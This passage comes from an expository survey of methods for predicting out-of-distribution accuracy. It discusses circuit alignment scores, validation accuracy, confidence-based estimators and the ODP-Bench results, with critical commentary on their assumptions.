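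The main test used 21 checkpoints from a single ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same categories, was −0.945, where lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10-C it was −0.641. That figure pools five levels of corruption, and a checkpoint has the same score at every level while its accuracy falls as corruption increases. Within single levels, the correlation was between −0.86 and −0.96.

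These correlations are less impressive than they look. Accuracy normally rises during training, so any quantity that changes steadily over the run, such as the number of epochs, will correlate with it. Hazratian and colleagues point out this problem in an experiment on classifying scientific papers, where the test papers come from later years. Two of their topological measures had correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 with accuracy on the later papers, but −0.29 and 0.37 after they controlled for the epoch and ID validation accuracy. They report no such correction for the CIFAR-10 run.

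They also compared five language models trained on MNLI and tested on HANS. Many of the geometric measures correlated strongly with MNLI accuracy, but more weakly and sometimes inconsistently with HANS accuracy. Five models are too few to establish whether these measures predict HANS accuracy.

### Comparing a model's circuits across domains

Geometric measures describe a model's features but not how the model computes them. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) study that computation in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* A *circuit* is the small set of neurons and connections in a network that produces a particular answer. If a model recognises dogs in photographs and dogs in paintings with the same circuit, it may also recognise dogs in a new style.

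Their *Circuit Alignment Score* compares circuits from two domains in three steps:

1. Find the circuit for each category in each domain.
2. Compute the similarity $S_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, of the circuit for category $i$ in the first domain and the circuit for category $j$ in the second.
3. Subtract the average similarity between different categories from the average similarity within the same category.

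For $c$ categories, this gives

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{S_{11} + S_{22} + \dots + S_{cc}}{c} - \frac{\text{sum of all the other } S_{ij}}{c(c-1)}.$$

Suppose the dog circuits in the two domains have a similarity of 0.9 and the horse circuits 0.7, while the two comparisons between a dog circuit and a horse circuit give 0.2 and 0.3. The score is $0.8 - 0.25 = 0.55$. It falls if the dog circuit changes between domains or if the dog and horse circuits become more alike.

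#### Which data the score uses

Banerjee and colleagues' method needs labelled data from at least two training domains, although the abstract describes prediction from "a trained model's weights alone". To find the circuits, they insert small extra modules into a pretrained network and train them on labelled images. They then trace which parts contribute to each category in each training domain, and average the score over all pairs of training domains. The method never uses the target domain. With only one training domain, it compares a circuit with itself, and rank correlations with OOD accuracy fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52.

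This requirement also limits what the score can detect. If a shortcut works in every training domain, a model that relies on it can use the same circuit in all of them and get a high score. The two-feature classifier would pass this test with either solution if the two features agreed in every domain.

#### Results on 48 models

The main experiment used PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven categories. The researchers trained models on three of the styles and tested them on the fourth. They combined four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation, which gives 48 models. Office-Home and DomainNet are similar benchmarks with more categories. The rank correlations with OOD accuracy were as follows:

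| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Similarity of activations across domains (CKA) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Validation accuracy on the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

CKA was the best of three standard measures that compare activations. The other two reached only 0.23 and 0.14 on PACS. Validation accuracy is a stronger baseline because it does better than CKA on all three benchmarks, and it is much easier to compute than a set of circuits.

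The table gives a rough idea of how much worse a developer's predictions are when they use only the loss surface. It probably exaggerates the difference, because it includes only one definition of sharpness and mixes architectures, whose loss surfaces have different dimensions and scales that make sharpness hard to compare. The circuit score also worked within a single architecture on PACS, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.95. The experiment did not compare runs that differ only in their seeds, so it doesn't show whether circuits could distinguish the 100 BERT models.

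#### What the guarantee assumes

Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes reliable as the number of domains grows. Take two models whose average scores over all possible domains differ by $m$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from one domain to another. With $M$ randomly chosen domains, the probability of ranking the two models in the wrong order is at most

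$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}.$$

With $m = \sigma = 0.1$ and three domains, the limit is one third. With $m = 0.05$, it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the domains are independent random draws, which is hard to apply to a benchmark whose designers chose four styles.

The theorem concerns the true ranking by circuit score, not by OOD accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues assume that whenever one model has higher average accuracy over all domains than another, it also has a higher average circuit score. This monotonicity assumption is essentially the claim that the score ranks models correctly. They prove that a model with perfect accuracy in every domain must have matching circuits, provided the domains overlap enough. They have no proof for imperfect models, but the correlation of 0.88 and the corresponding correlations on the other benchmarks suggest that the assumption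 holds approximately for these models.

### Accuracy on held-out data

Validation accuracy is worth considering as a predictor because developers nearly always measure it. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of many models on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. On several natural shifts, including new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, OOD accuracy rose almost linearly with ID accuracy once they put both on a suitable scale. The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, where a model must recognise tumour tissue in slides from a new hospital.

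A relationship like this makes it easy to choose between a model with 80% ID accuracy and one with 95%, but it is much less useful when models have nearly equal ID accuracy, which is when a developer most needs help choosing. In D'Amour and colleagues' extension of the BERT experiment, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07. A shortcut can also raise ID accuracy, so the most accurate model may be the one that relies on it most.

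The ranking of networks can even reverse when the task changes. In the linear probes, CIFAR-10 test accuracy had a correlation as low as −0.96 with accuracy on new categories, so networks that did better on the original task tended to have less transferable features. But validation accuracy is still hard to beat as a predictor when the categories stay the same. On corrupted and perturbed CIFAR-10 images, choosing networks by validation accuracy worked about as well as choosing them by the best sharpness measures. On PACS, only the circuit score clearly beat it among the methods that used no target data.

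### Unlabelled examples of the new data

Methods on the fourth rung can respond to the particular shift, because they use the model's predictions on the new data.

Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's accuracy on the validation data. It then estimates the model's accuracy on the target data as the share of target examples above the same threshold. The validation examples above the threshold need not be the ones the model classified correctly, since only the two shares have to match.

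The method works if the model becomes less confident about as often as it becomes wrong. The two-feature classifier shows how this can fail. On the shifted examples, both the good and the bad solution give scores of 1 or −1, as in training. If we take the size of the score as confidence, every answer passes the threshold and the estimated accuracy is 100% for both solutions, even though the bad one gets every example wrong. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can avoid such errors without assumptions about the shift.

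Confidence can also mislead if a model gives the same answer to everything. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend measures that also consider how widely the answers spread over the categories. Their preferred measure is the *nuclear norm*. Arrange the predicted probabilities in a table $P$ with a row for each of $n$ examples and a column for each of $k$ categories, add up the table's singular values (which measure its size along independent directions), and divide by a constant:

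$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n, k)\,n}}.$$

For 100 pictures of cats and dogs, a model that gives "dog" a probability of 100% for half the pictures and "cat" 100% for the other half scores 1. A model that gives "dog" 100% for every picture scores 0.71, and one that gives both animals 50% for every picture scores 0.5.

#### How reliable these methods are

For ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested ten methods on 29 shifted test sets with 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. They call a method effective if the correlation is above 0.7. The following table includes average thresholded confidence and a method based on how often different models give the same answer.

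| Test set | What changes | Thresholded confidence | Agreement between models | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.932 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| PACS | Image style | 0.708 | 0.909 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, hardest group | Background contradicts the shortcut | 0.219 | 0.473 | 1 |
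| ImageNet-Vid | Video frames | −0.095 | 0.654 | 3 |

Thresholded confidence is effective on 19 of the 29 test sets in ODP-Bench, and agreement on 20, including many natural shifts. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work well on artificial corruptions but not on complex natural shifts, which understates how well these two do. The nuclear norm is effective on only seven test sets, despite its good results in Deng and colleagues' experiments, possibly because ODP-Bench often ranks models with different architectures together, which is harder than ranking models of the same kind.

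Methods that use target data don't always forecast better than methods that don't. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison on PACS, validation accuracy, which needs no target data, had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.72 for agreement and 0.58 for thresholded confidence.

The methods did worst on three test sets where a shortcut from training gives the wrong answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently misclassify blond men. Yu and colleagues checked whether small subgroups are difficult in general by testing five methods separately on each PACS category. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so the shortcut is the more likely cause.

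The design of these test sets contributes to some of the failures. The hardest group in Waterbirds consists entirely of waterbirds photographed over land. One method in the benchmark, confidence optimal transport, estimates accuracy by comparing the mix of predicted categories with the mix in the validation data, which contains both kinds of bird. A perfect model would predict "waterbird" for every image in this group, so the method would greatly underestimate its accuracy. The method's rank correlation with accuracy on this group was −0.960. Another method, which uses only the change in the model's average confidence, reached 0.825 on the same images. Without labels, a developer could not have told from the scores which method to trust.
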